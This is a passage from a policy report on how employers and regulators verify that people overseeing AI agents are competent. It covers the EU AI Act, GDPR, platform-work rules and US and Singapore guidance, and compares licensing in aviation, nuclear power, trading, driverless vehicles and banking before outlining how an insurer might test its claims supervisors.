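- Wrong matches that get past both: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%
- Right matches that at least one rejects: 1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 15.4%

The second check cuts missed errors from 20% to 4% but nearly doubles false alarms. Much of the gain disappears if the second checker can see the first one's answer and tends to agree with it. Even in this case, the Act requires a second competent person but does not require either person to be tested.

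### Which supervisors the Act covers

The claims supervisor's agents would probably not count as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but the draft excludes home insurance. It also excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or calculate how much to pay. Article 26(2) would therefore probably not apply to an AI version of Cigna's list used by a private insurer in Europe, even though the system would decide whether patients' claims were paid.

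The high-risk rules could still apply to the insurer in two ways. First, the Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or traits. If the agents began to assign difficult claims by comparing handlers' past results, the insurer could be deploying a high-risk system to manage its own staff. Second, the vendor's marketing could make the agents high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system presented as suitable for almost any purpose, without consistent limits, will count as intended for high-risk uses too. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them.

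Employers may hope that adding a human reviewer will take a system off the high-risk list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) rejects this in capitals: there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". The draft guidelines support that, but they are slightly more complicated. They start from the purpose of the system, which a reviewer doesn't change. A provider can nevertheless claim an exemption if the system only does one of the following:

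- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- prepares material for a later assessment

The kind and degree of human involvement can help to show that a task is this limited. But a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare material. A system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, never qualifies for the exemption. The recruitment tool that marked candidates red, amber or green would almost certainly be high-risk, whether or not a manager clicked the button.

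The European Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the high-risk rules. For example, an agent that only sorts CVs into folders would lose its exemption if the next agent used its work to rank the applicants.

For the exemption on past decisions, the draft defines "proper" human review as meaningful and comprehensive, and requires the reviewer to consider the material behind the original assessment as well as the system's result. Signing refusals in batches without seeing a file would not qualify. This definition applies only to that exemption, not to oversight of high-risk systems in general.

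The European Commission published the draft guidelines in May, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be the natural place to explain what "necessary competence" means.

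Outside the high-risk category, an employer in the EU still has a lighter duty under Article 4, on AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 it has instead required them to support the development of that literacy, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm expects this change to reduce an employer's risk if an individual turns out to know too little. A course on how agents work might satisfy Article 4 without showing that anyone can catch a wrong settlement. The softer wording doesn't weaken Article 26(2), and the European Commission said when describing its original proposal that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

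### When inspections can begin, and what an inspector could ask for

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to begin in August 2026, but White & Case gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list, such as those used in recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

Until then no authority can penalise a company for breaching Article 26(2), so there are no decisions showing how much evidence would be enough.

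Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for providers, only in October 2026. The standards on human oversight are still in draft.

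Some overseers may remain outside the rules for years after 2027. A high-risk system in use before the rules start to apply will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities will have to make theirs comply by August 2030. An employer with a ten-year-old scoring tool could therefore avoid a duty that applies to a competitor with a new one. AI agents change more often than such tools, and regulators may have to decide whether replacing an agent's underlying language model counts as a significant change.

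When inspections begin, the national bodies that enforce the Act, called market surveillance authorities, will have some records to examine. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. These logs could show how long a reviewer had a case open and how often she rejected the system's advice, but not whether the advice was right. The European Commission text also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk.

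Some deployers will also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, and notify the authority of the results. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Under Article 27, the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. The Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, and its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Because deployers complete the assessment before the system goes into use, it can't show how the overseers later perform.

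The Act doesn't list the documents that would prove competence. A sensible inspector would probably ask for a written statement of the overseer's powers, records of her training on this system, and some evidence that she can judge its output. If she had never overridden the system, the inspector might ask why. Employers have a reason to prepare, since a breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

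### Protection for people who overrule the machine

The AI Act requires the overseer to have authority but, unlike the EU's Platform Work Directive, doesn't expressly protect her if her employer resents how she uses it. The directive covers companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app, whether or not those people are employees.

Under Article 10, a platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions effectively. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override an automated decision. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing it. A similar rule would have benefited NaviHealth's case managers, who dealt with patients rather than platform workers and risked dismissal if they strayed too far from an algorithm's projections.

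This makes an override less risky for the overseer, but it can't remove every pressure. A manager could leave an overseer's job unchanged but praise colleagues who finish faster. The overseer would then have to show that this was adverse treatment and that her overrides were the reason for it.

Article 10 also allows only a human being to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to take a decision that does similar harm. The Dutch authority fined Uber under data protection law for suspending drivers without human intervention. Such suspensions would also break Article 10 if it applied to them.

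The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions on workers at least every two years and involve the workers' representatives. The representatives receive the results, which workers and the authorities can also request. This gives outsiders regular evidence about the decisions, which the AI Act does not. But the evaluation only has to cover the effects on workers, so the platform doesn't have to count how many wrong suspensions its overseers caught.

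Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive mostly creates duties for companies through such laws, so a platform's duties to its overseers and the penalties for breaking the rules depend on the country.

### When a human decision counts as human

Data protection law could affect the claims team even if the AI Act doesn't, because it applies to decisions about people whether or not the software is high-risk. The main test is whether a person really took part in the decision.

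The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with that person's explicit consent. Official European guidance from 2018 adds that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the overseer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

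In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a decision isn't automated because a person makes the final call. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

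After the SCHUFA ruling, how often people depart from a system's output becomes relevant evidence, but an inspector can't tell good judgement from habit by that rate alone. On the claims team, where 94% of the agents' decisions are right, a perfect supervisor would agree 94% of the time, and one who never looked at a claim would agree every time. The inspector would also have to know which of the agents' decisions were wrong.

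British law has moved further from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies may now automate many significant decisions, provided they tell the person about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and give her access to human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

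An insurer could therefore let its AI agents refuse burst-pipe claims on their own, if it provided these safeguards. Whether a decision counts as significant would depend on its effects. Refusing to pay for a flooded kitchen might be significant, while deducting £20 from the payout for a carpet probably wouldn't be. But when a customer contests a refusal, somebody has to review it, and a reviewer who only repeats the agent's reasons would be of little help to her.

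The ICO, in its 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, uses a test of authority, discretion and competence to decide whether a person's involvement is meaningful. On the claims team these can come apart:

- Authority: the supervisor may change the agent's decision, but her deputy may not do so on his own.
- Discretion: she is free to weigh the circumstances of a claim. A rule that she must accept every proposal above a certain confidence score would take this away, even if her title stayed the same.
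- Competence: she understands the policy and the agent's output well enough to see that the settlement is wrong.

A reviewer can have all three and still not use them, like the recruitment managers who only glanced at the red candidates. An employer therefore has to show both that the reviewer had all three and what she did with the case.

### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to train and assess the people who operate "high-impact" AI, so that they can interpret its output and manage the risks. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal.

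By using the word "assess", the memorandum goes further than Article 26(2), which doesn't expressly require an assessment of anyone. But it prescribes no test, pass mark or error rate. An agency could use a short quiz or a day of realistic cases, and these would give very different evidence. The agency also initially judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, though the agency has to track waivers and report them to the Office. The memorandum doesn't bind private insurers.

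The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, offers American companies voluntary guidance. Item MAP 3.4 of its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document how they make sure operators are proficient, including any relevant standards and certifications. The accompanying playbook suggests developing their own certification procedures for operating an AI system in a defined context, and explaining what falls outside the system's operating limits.

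This is the closest any of these texts comes to an exam, and the employer would write it. An internal certificate can be much narrower than a public one. The insurer could certify the supervisor for claims up to £2,000 with the current version of the agents, and list the cases she has to pass to a specialist. But the insurer would still have a reason to make the certificate easy to get.

Singapore's framework for agents, revised in May 2026, is also voluntary. IMDA recommends training the people who approve agents' actions and then auditing whether their approvals work. The audit matters more, because it could reveal a supervisor who passed the training but later began approving everything. IMDA lets each organisation decide how to run the audit and what result is acceptable.

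### Who has to show that a supervisor is competent

| Text | Whom it covers | Who must be competent, and in what | Who judges | Evidence it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | People assigned to oversight; the content is undefined | The deployer, then a national authority | Logs; for some deployers, an impact assessment |
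| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI generally | Staff who work with AI; general AI literacy | The employer, then a national authority | None specified |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Work platforms, through national law | People who oversee automated decisions; enough to override them | The platform, then national authorities | An evaluation of effects on workers at least every two years |
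| GDPR and UK GDPR, with official guidance | Organisations making significant decisions about people | The reviewer; enough to change the decision | The organisation, then a regulator or court | Whatever shows that a person meaningfully took part |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Operators; interpreting output and managing risk | The agency | Training and assessment, in a form the agency chooses |
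| NIST, MAP 3.4 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Operators and practitioners; the system's performance and limits | The organisation | Its own documented procedures |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Any organisation, voluntarily | People who approve agents' actions; recognising failures | The organisation | Audits of whether approvals work |

None of these texts requires a supervisor to catch a given share of errors. A separate sector rule may require a licence for the underlying profession, for example where only a doctor may deny a patient treatment, but that licence wouldn't show that the doctor can oversee an AI system.

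The AI Act requires supervisors to be competent but doesn't expressly require a record of their competence, so it would be too strong to say that every deployer has a legal duty to test them. An authority short of staff might accept a certificate of attendance. The case for keeping better evidence is strongest under data protection law, because the GDPR and its British counterpart require organisations to show that they comply. A company that waits for a dispute before deciding what its supervisors should be able to do may lack the evidence it needs, as Uber did in the Amsterdam appeal.

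The freedom to set the standard also puts honest employers at a disadvantage. If the insurer records that its supervisor caught 12 of 15 wrong settlements, a customer's lawyer could point to the three she missed, while a competitor that tested nobody would have no such figure to disclose. A regulator could reduce that disadvantage by counting a missing test against an employer more heavily than an imperfect score. The Commission could do this early, in its planned guidelines on deployers' duties.

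## How do other fields check people who supervise machines?

An insurer that has to set its own standard can look at fields that have done so for longer. Air traffic control, nuclear power, algorithmic trading, driverless transport and bank modelling all rely on people who work with an automated system or question its results. Controllers and reactor operators need an official licence and must also show they are competent at the site where they work. British trading firms certify their own staff without an outside exam, which is closest to what the insurer would have to do.

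### Air traffic control: permission for one place

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out several layers of permission to work for air traffic controllers in *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* and the rules that follow it. A student licence lets a trainee handle live traffic under an instructor. A full licence carries one or more ratings for types of service, such as aerodrome control (aircraft at and around an airport) or area control (aircraft en route).

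To work alone, an air traffic controller needs both a rating and a unit endorsement, which covers named sectors or working positions at one unit. A controller who moves to Milan after ten years in Lyon keeps her rating, but has to complete Milan's course and pass its assessments before working there alone.

EASA's guidance applies the same idea to remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras. A controller should have a separate endorsement for each airport, even if they could handle two from the same building. By that logic, a claims supervisor who moved from burst pipe claims to subsidence claims would need a new check, even if her desk and her agents' software stayed the same.

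An air traffic controller's employer writes a unit competence scheme, which sets the rules for keeping an endorsement, and the national authority has to approve it. An endorsement lasts three years at most, and under EASA's guidance, one that lasts longer than a year should come with extra monitoring. To extend it, a controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training, and passed an assessment. The scheme must also set a limit, of at most 90 days in a row, on how long a controller can be away from the position.

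According to the guidance, an assessor should judge practical skill in live traffic, either over a period of normal work or by sitting beside the controller for a dedicated session. The assessor looks at skills such as planning, prioritising, decision-making and teamwork. Because real emergencies can't be scheduled for an exam, controllers handle them in a simulator or answer questions about them. The oral exam should test whether controllers know why a procedure exists as well as what it is.

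A controller who knows that an assessor is coming may be unusually careful during a live assessment, and traffic may be light that day. EASA addresses the second problem by asking units with busy seasons to make their assessments reflect the heavier traffic. The insurer could similarly assess its supervisor on claims from a storm instead of those from an ordinary day.

A controller who fails any part should not work under that endorsement until she passes, though she may have to repeat only the part she failed. If the endorsement expires, she has to complete the unit's course again. The scheme must provide for appeals and fair treatment, and under the guidance the results stay confidential between the assessor and the person assessed. These protections matter because a failed assessment stops her from doing her job.

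*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) makes the standard more explicit by introducing competency-based training and assessment, mostly from January 2029. Each performance criterion will combine an observable behaviour, the conditions in which it must occur, and the acceptable level of performance. For example, the claims supervisor might have to pause agents that use the wrong excess (the behaviour) on a day with 240 decisions (the condition) within an hour of the first wrong payment (the acceptable level). "Understands automation bias" would not qualify as a criterion because an assessor can't observe it.

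### Nuclear reactors: the plant has to want you

A US reactor operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a particular plant. Under the 2011 edition of the federal code, the plant's owner must request the exam and certify that the applicant has met the plant's own requirements and that the plant needs another operator (GPO, 2011). People therefore can't pay for a licence themselves and then look for a job, as they can with an AI certificate.

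The NRC, an outside regulator, sets the standards for both the written exam and the operating test, according to *§ 55.40 Implementation* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal code. The operating test includes work on a control room simulator, where examiners can create a failure that an operator may never meet in a whole career.

After that, the plant does most of the checking. The text on FindLaw requires operators to complete a requalification programme that the plant has developed and the NRC has approved. Each cycle lasts at most two years. Operators must pass a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test. The plant normally gives these tests and certifies the results, but the NRC may give its own. This power comes from rules that took effect in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal.

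The licence also expires after six years. The NRC renews it only if it finds that the operator is still competent and healthy, has passed the requalification tests, and is still needed at the named plant. Operators who haven't stood enough shifts must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before they return to the controls. According to the eCFR, those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift.

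CustomsMobile's *§ 55.35*, a copy of the federal rule, requires new applicants who fail to wait two months after the first refusal before reapplying, six months after the second, and two years after each later one. The employer must describe the applicant's extra training in every new application. These rules make it hard to pass by retaking the test until the questions happen to be easy.

The rule on exemptions gives the clearest reason for a local check. An operator with long recent experience at a comparable plant can ask the NRC to waive the exam. But under *§ 55.47* (CustomsMobile), the NRC must still find that the operator has learned the new plant's procedures and can run the plant safely.

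Some of these details may change because an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months. NRC officials said in March 2026 that they were on course to meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

### Algorithmic trading: the firm certifies its own people

A trading algorithm sets the timing, price and quantity of its trades without human input, and it can lose a large sum before anyone has time to read an alert. Unlike controllers, the people responsible for the algorithm don't need a state licence, so regulators have made the firm responsible for their competence.

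EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its algorithms. These staff must understand the firm's systems and strategies, how to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal duties. The firm defines the skills its staff need, keeps those skills current through training, and evaluates the staff regularly. The regulation sets no exam, pass mark or fixed interval for these evaluations.

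It is more specific about the people who are supposed to object. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts, and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and compliance staff must be able to reach whoever can do this. The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. The deputy on the claims team would struggle in such a firm, because he has to wait for a director before he can pause an agent.

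Britain kept a version of these rules when it left the EU. It also has a certification regime. Under that regime, as it stood when the Treasury proposed changes in July 2025, a financial firm may not let an employee do certain jobs unless it has certified her as fit and proper to do them. These jobs include approving the use of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and having significant responsibility for monitoring whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations.

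Before issuing the certificate, the firm considers the person's honesty and reputation, her financial soundness, and her competence for the job. It can take qualifications and training into account, but it has to reach its own conclusion. The certificate states which part of the firm's business the person will be involved in and lasts for twelve months, after which the firm has to assess her again. If the firm decides against a certificate, she can't continue in that job. The firm might retrain, move or dismiss her, and it must give her written reasons for any steps it proposes to take.

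The certificate does not transfer when she changes employers. The next firm has to obtain references covering the previous six years, which can reveal past problems, and decide for itself whether she can supervise its algorithms.

Until 2016, the British regulator vetted a much larger group of bank staff before they could start work than it does now. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that this had created a largely illusory impression of control over individuals, and it wanted banks to take responsibility for the people they employed. An outside credential can be less rigorous than an internal one, because a regulator that approves thousands of people from their paperwork may learn less about them than their managers already know.

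But managers also have reasons not to act on what they know. A firm that refuses a certificate may lose a profitable trader or have to admit it gave the job to the wrong person. The regime counters this by making named senior managers answerable for their areas and letting regulators examine the firm's decisions afterwards. Unlike an aviation authority with a unit competence scheme, the regulator doesn't approve each firm's assessment method in advance, so a weak annual review can go unnoticed for years.

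A second criticism is that the certificate covers too many things at once. Criminal records and unpaid debts are easy for an employer to check, and competence, which is harder to judge, may get less attention. An honest, solvent and well-qualified person could still fail to notice that an algorithm had begun to behave strangely. The regime does not require the firm to show her such an algorithm and see what she does.

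Firms have complained mostly about the cost of repeating the assessment every year, even if nothing about the person or the job has changed. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification requirements out of the statute, so that regulators could replace them with more flexible ones. In the same month the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, proposed removing some duplicate certification for people with overlapping roles. Firms are right that they learn little from repeating a background check when nothing has changed. A yearly test of skill would be worth more, because skill can decline without showing in a person's file.

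A trading error at Citigroup shows how much a certificate does not cover. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up alert without reading all its warnings. The bank's monitoring staff were also too slow to escalate alerts. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 for failures in its systems and controls.

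The regulators did not find that the bank had certified the wrong people, so the case doesn't prove that certification failed. Either a more alert trader or a hard limit that nobody could override would have helped. Similarly, a cap on what an agent can pay protects the insurer against a huge mistaken settlement better than a supervisor with an excellent certificate does.

The British regime also covers insurers, but its algorithmic trading function doesn't extend to software that settles burst-pipe claims. The claims supervisor might need a certificate for another reason, such as managing an important part of the business, but overseeing twelve AI agents would not by itself have required one under the 2025 rules. The insurer could voluntarily copy the annual certificate and add the practical test that the trading regime lacks.

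### Driverless vehicles: an engineer or a trained assistant

German traffic law now requires a vehicle that drives itself in an approved area to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle can stop safely and propose crossing a solid line to get round it. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to allow it. She doesn't steer the vehicle or have to watch it continuously.

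The German ordinance of 2022 requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence for the type of vehicle supervised, and training from the vehicle's manufacturer. The technical qualification is general, while the manufacturer's training is specific to the system. The ordinance mostly sets entry requirements and has nothing like the controller's recurring assessment in live traffic. The main sanction falls on the operator, because the authorities can act against its permission to run the vehicle if it doesn't meet its duties.

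The United States has no federal licence for people who assist driverless cars remotely, and state rules differ. Under California's rules for driverless testing, as they stood when the state proposed a broad revision in April 2025, the manufacturer had to run a training programme and certify that each remote operator had completed it and held the right class of driving licence. The rules did not require operators to have an engineering degree.

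An engineer may better understand why a sensor has failed, but an experienced driver may be quicker to see that crossing the line would endanger a cyclist. Neither the German degree nor the Californian training certificate shows that its holder makes good decisions when a car needs help. The German requirement also makes supervisors scarce and expensive, which gives operators a reason to assign more vehicles to each of them.

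### Banks: three conditions for an effective objection

Banks use statistical models to decide things like who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. US regulators don't license the people who check these models, but in 2011 they issued guidance on what a useful check requires. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its letter introducing the guidance that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

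A supervisor needs competence, incentive and influence together. One of Cigna's medical directors may have been competent to judge a claim, but the monthly scorecard gave him an incentive not to open the file. The deputy on the claims team has the competence and probably the incentive, but not the influence. A director who can stop all twelve agents with one phone call has the influence, but he may not know which claims are wrong.

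The idea applies mainly to people who validate a model before and during its use, not to those who approve its output all day. It is still helpful for supervisors because it treats a failure to object as a problem the organisation may have caused. The AI Act's list of competence, training and authority does not include incentives.

On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but describes its parts a little differently, as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Independence covers less than incentives did in the 2011 guidance, because a reviewer could report to a separate department, and so count as independent, while her bonus still depended on how quickly she approved models.

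The new guidance is also less strict. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance does not require anyone to pass a test, and it sets no interval for rechecking a bank's reviewers.

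A footnote in the bank regulators' guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

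This left banks without detailed guidance on the systems that were changing fastest. American Banker reported that bankers would have to resolve many of their concerns about agents themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had a duty to manage the risks. Examiners seem to have agreed. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that by the summer they were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations.

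The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong and how much power a bank has handed over than on how advanced the software is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

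The framework also distinguishes a person who approves an action beforehand from one who monitors the system while it runs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the second role as active monitoring with "authority and practical ability to intervene". The word "practical" would exclude a supervisor whose job description allows her to stop an agent but who doesn't have the login to do it. The framework creates no binding requirement for banks, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly as the technology changes.

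### Why a licence doesn't replace the local check

| Field | Outside credential | Local check | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, EU | Licence with ratings | Unit endorsement, under a scheme the authority approves | At least every three years, with limits on time away | No work under that endorsement until the controller passes |
| Nuclear reactors, US | Federal licence for a named plant | The plant's own requirements and requalification programme | Operating test every year; written exam in each cycle of up to two years | New applicants wait two months, then six, then two years |
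| Algorithmic trading, UK | None for the algorithm role | The firm certifies that the person is fit and proper | Every year under the 2025 rules | No certificate, so the person can't do that job |
| Driverless vehicles, Germany | Technical qualification and driving licence | Training from the vehicle's manufacturer | No recurring practical exam comparable to the controller's | Authorities can act against the operator's permission |
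| Bank models, US | None | The bank arranges effective challenge | The bank decides | Regulators act only on unsafe practices or breaches of law |

The two fields with the strongest licences, air traffic control and nuclear power, also have the most demanding local checks. Their regulators require both because even a good general licence doesn't show that someone can do the job at a particular site. An air traffic controller's rating shows that she can keep aircraft apart using radar, while her endorsement shows that she can do it in a specific airspace, with its own routes, procedures and neighbouring sectors.

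An AI certificate can at best serve the same purpose as the rating. Even a certificate that met every requirement of ISO/IEC 17024 couldn't show that a supervisor would recognise last year's excess in this insurer's documents.

It is less certain that a local check needs an outside exam alongside it. British trading firms have no outside exam for the people who approve algorithms, so a local check can exist by itself, but then nobody outside the firm has confirmed that it works. In air traffic control, the employer designs the assessment and an authority approves the design, which avoids the need for a national exam for every task. Insurers have no equivalent authority, but an insurer's internal auditors could review the test, or the insurer could exchange assessors with another firm in the industry.

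The regimes also require a permission that people can lose. A controller whose endorsement has expired can't work the position it covers, however senior she is, whereas a training record never expires. If the claims supervisor failed a test but was still approving settlements the next morning, the insurer would have measured her competence without acting on the result.

None of this proves that these rules make people better at catching a machine's mistakes. Air travel is safe for many reasons, including better aircraft, warning systems and careful accident investigation. Regulators also did not introduce unit endorsements as a controlled experiment. The rules are better evidence of what experienced regulators consider necessary than of how many errors each requirement prevents.

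### How far does the comparison hold for AI agents?

Reactors and radar systems change slowly. Engineers know many of the ways they fail, some from accidents such as Three Mile Island. A simulator can reproduce a stuck valve because its designers know what the instruments would show. The plant also has written procedures for what the operator should do next.

People who supervise AI agents have much less to rely on than people who supervise machines in other fields. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that decades of research on aviation and nuclear power have dealt with similar oversight problems. But they argue that AI adds new ones, partly because AI systems act over several steps, are hard to see into, depend on one another, and change in performance over time. Developers also put new versions into use sooner.

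Trading is a partial exception, because firms can change their algorithms often. The British regime therefore covers the person who approves an algorithm or any material change to it. But a trading algorithm has a narrower job than most agents. It buys and sells, and a firm can check its orders against fixed limits within seconds. A claims agent may read a builder's report, write to a customer and interpret an exclusion in the policy, and the insurer may learn of a mistake only when the customer complains.

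A single test is less informative when the work is open-ended, because a supervisor who catches wrong sums may still miss a misleading letter. A narrow internal certificate, like those NIST's playbook suggests, reduces this problem only if the insurer limits the agents' permissions to the work the certificate covers. Those limits remove some of the flexibility that made agents attractive, but without them the supervisor would oversee work she had not been tested on.

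Frequent updates make a fixed expiry date less useful. Suppose the vendor changes the agents every month and the insurer tests its supervisor every January. Her test then covers the current version for only one month of the year. Testing her after every update, at half a day each time, would take six working days a year, and her deputy would need the same. That may be reasonable for large payments but excessive for £20 carpet claims.

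A better trigger is a change that could affect her ability to notice mistakes. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests that banks reassess each use of AI when material changes occur, and mentions dependence on continuously updated models from outside suppliers as a reason to adapt the checks. It is hard to decide which changes are material. A new language model underneath the agents probably counts, even if the vendor calls it a minor improvement and the screens look the same, while new wording on a button probably doesn't.

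When equipment or working methods change, air traffic controllers take conversion training, and the unit competence scheme must include the employer's method for examining what they have learned. The insurer could similarly run a new version of the agents on old claims, have the supervisor check the results, and switch over only when she has passed. This requires the insurer to control when the update arrives, which it may not be able to do if it rents its agents from a vendor.

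## How can an organisation test its own supervisors?

Running a new version of the agents on old claims is one part of a local competence check. This is an organisation's own test of whether a named person can supervise a named system on a named task. In a full check, the organisation would also hide known errors in live work, time how long the supervisor takes to stop the agents, review what happened to earlier overrides, and finish by issuing a written permission with an expiry date. Nobody appears to have published results from the whole sequence, but several of its parts have a track record in other fields.

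The insurer should score judgement and authority separately. The deputy on the claims team would probably do well at finding hidden errors and badly at stopping the agents, because he can't pause one without a director. If the insurer gave him only an overall mark, it might send him on a course when he needs the director to give him the power to pause agents himself.

### Deciding which errors matter

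Before writing any test, the insurer has to decide which mistakes the supervisor is there to catch. For burst-pipe claims, the list might be:

- a refusal that the policy doesn't allow
- a payment that is wrong by more than £50, for instance because of last year's excess
- a letter that misleads the customer about her rights
- an action outside the agent's task, such as opening another customer's file

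Each type of error needs its own pass mark, because an unlawful refusal does more harm than a £60 overpayment. A pass covers only the types of error on the list, so a supervisor tested only on sums has not shown that she would notice a misleading letter.

The test should resemble the job. NIST's suggested actions on operators, reproduced on myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*, include testing in scenarios similar to actual use. If a supervisor normally has one minute per claim while four handlers interrupt her, the test should have the same time limit and interruptions, not a quiet room and ten minutes per claim.

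### A test on past claims

An insurer can most safely start by testing a claims supervisor on closed claims, where her mistakes can't harm customers. The insurer mixes wrong proposals from the AI agents with sound ones, and she approves or rejects each. Two experienced handlers should first settle every claim independently, so that her decisions can be marked against theirs. Leaving out the claims on which the handlers disagree makes the test fairer, but also easier than her actual job.

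Customers or auditors caught most of the past mistakes that the insurer knows about. A test built only from those mistakes would leave out errors that nobody noticed. To find those, the handlers would have to rework a random batch of closed claims from scratch. They should also look for settlements that came out right by luck, like the fruit-fly analysis that used a single fly.

The supervisor should settle some of the claims without seeing the agent's proposal. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call a person over-reliant when she follows AI advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. Comparing the claims she settles alone with those where she sees a proposal helps to separate over-reliance from ignorance. If she settles exclusion cases correctly alone but approves wrong proposals on similar ones, she knows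 the policy and is trusting the agent too much. If she gets both wrong, she needs to learn about exclusions.

Asking supervisors how sure they are of each test answer takes almost no extra effort. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose advice appears in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends that reviewers record their confidence before and after checking an AI system's work. High confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign, because supervisors who don't know they are guessing won't ask for help.

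### How many errors the test needs

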